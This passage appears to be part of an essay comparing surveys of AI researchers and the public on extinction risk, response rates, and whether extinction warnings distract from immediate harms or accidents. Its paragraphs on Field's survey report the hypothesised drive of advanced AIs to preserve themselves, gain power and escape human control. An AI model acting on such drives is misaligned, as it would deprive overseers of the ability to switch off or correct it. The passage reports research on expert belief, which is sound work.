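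Grace says that funding for such work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to paying respondents, to attract people who don't care about the subject.

Her answer about who replied is stronger. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample could have included. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to hear a talk about extinction, gave a median about ten times as high.

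Grace's evidence makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the 5%. But it also supports the other critics. If people who can't remember ever thinking about a question give the same answer as people who have, "5%" may be what researchers write out of politeness when they think something is unlikely but don't really know.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London also criticise surveys that ask for the probability of extinction. AI Impacts criticises their method in turn, putting their response rate at 4% and its own at 15%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% includes only the replies that the London team analysed, whereas the 15% includes everyone who replied to AI Impacts, even the few who didn't finish. If we count only people who finished, the rates are about 5% and 14%, so AI Impacts still has a clearly higher response rate.

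The results of the two surveys conflict less than the published interpretations of them. Both are consistent with many people in the field thinking there is a real chance of extinction, but few making it their main worry. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers said that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Misinformation also came far ahead of existential risk in the London survey.

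### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind these estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship on which he did the study.

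Of these experts, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The safety researchers among them don't account for this result, since even if all of them agreed, so did about three-quarters of the other experts. But people can agree that researchers should be concerned without being worried themselves. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". The two shares add to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. They may have thought, reasonably, that a danger can get too much publicity and still deserve some professional attention.

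Field found that experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved system, and that the risks were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Experts who saw AI as an agent that might escape control expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

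Those who held the tool view were also less familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining power. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. Scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

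None of the nine statements in the survey concerns an accident or a public backlash. The closest is that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and only 17% agreed with it. In an optional comment, one respondent doubted that today's methods could ever lead to AGI, a premise of most extinction scenarios, but worried about people using AI where it doesn't belong, for example to drive a car. That worry resembles Wooldridge's scenario of a faulty update for self-driving cars.

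Wooldridge himself seems to hold the tool view, since he calls chatbots "glorified spreadsheets". But a tool can fail without having goals of its own, as a bridge does when it collapses. The division Field found may therefore predict who fears extinction much better than it predicts who fears a discrediting accident.

### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Van Erven also alleged that talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. If people can only worry about so much, those who hear a lot about the end of humanity might stop caring about discrimination or privacy. By the same reasoning, they might stop preparing for an accident that everyone would survive.

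*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

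This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, because hearings, research grants and front pages are limited. A Senate committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence can't hold one on biased hiring software that month. The experiments also compared extinction with immediate harms, so they don't directly test whether fear of extinction reduces fear of a Chernobyl moment.

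Polls suggest that the public can distinguish between these dangers and still worry about both. In the ABC News poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The London survey, by contrast, asked for only one main worry, so believers in AGI may have named hype less often partly because some named existential risk instead.

Warnings of extinction could make a Chernobyl moment more likely. People who had never heard them might blame a long blackout on one company's poor security, while people who had heard for months that AI could escape control and kill everyone might think this was starting to happen and blame AI as a whole. An accident that the world survived could also make the warnings look exaggerated. No experiment appears to have tested either reaction.

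### The question nobody has asked

No published study appears to have surveyed the same people about both an accident that discredits AI and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey comes closest, because one panel estimated the chances of both a small disaster and an enormous one. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it progressed slowly, and a 5% chance if it progressed rapidly. The median estimate for the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was 62%.

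These experts evidently regard the two events as very different, since they consider the smaller one at least twelve times as likely. But the institute's summary gives separate medians, so it doesn't show whether the people who gave high answers to one question also gave high answers to the other. The panel also didn't say whether either event would destroy confidence in AI. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not be extinction, and the survivors could turn against AI.

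To measure the relationship, a survey would have to ask each person about the chance of extinction and about the claims behind the fear that an accident will turn the public against AI. About a thousand respondents would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1. AI Impacts already asks thousands of researchers about extinction and how fast they want AI to progress, so its next survey would need only two or three more questions.
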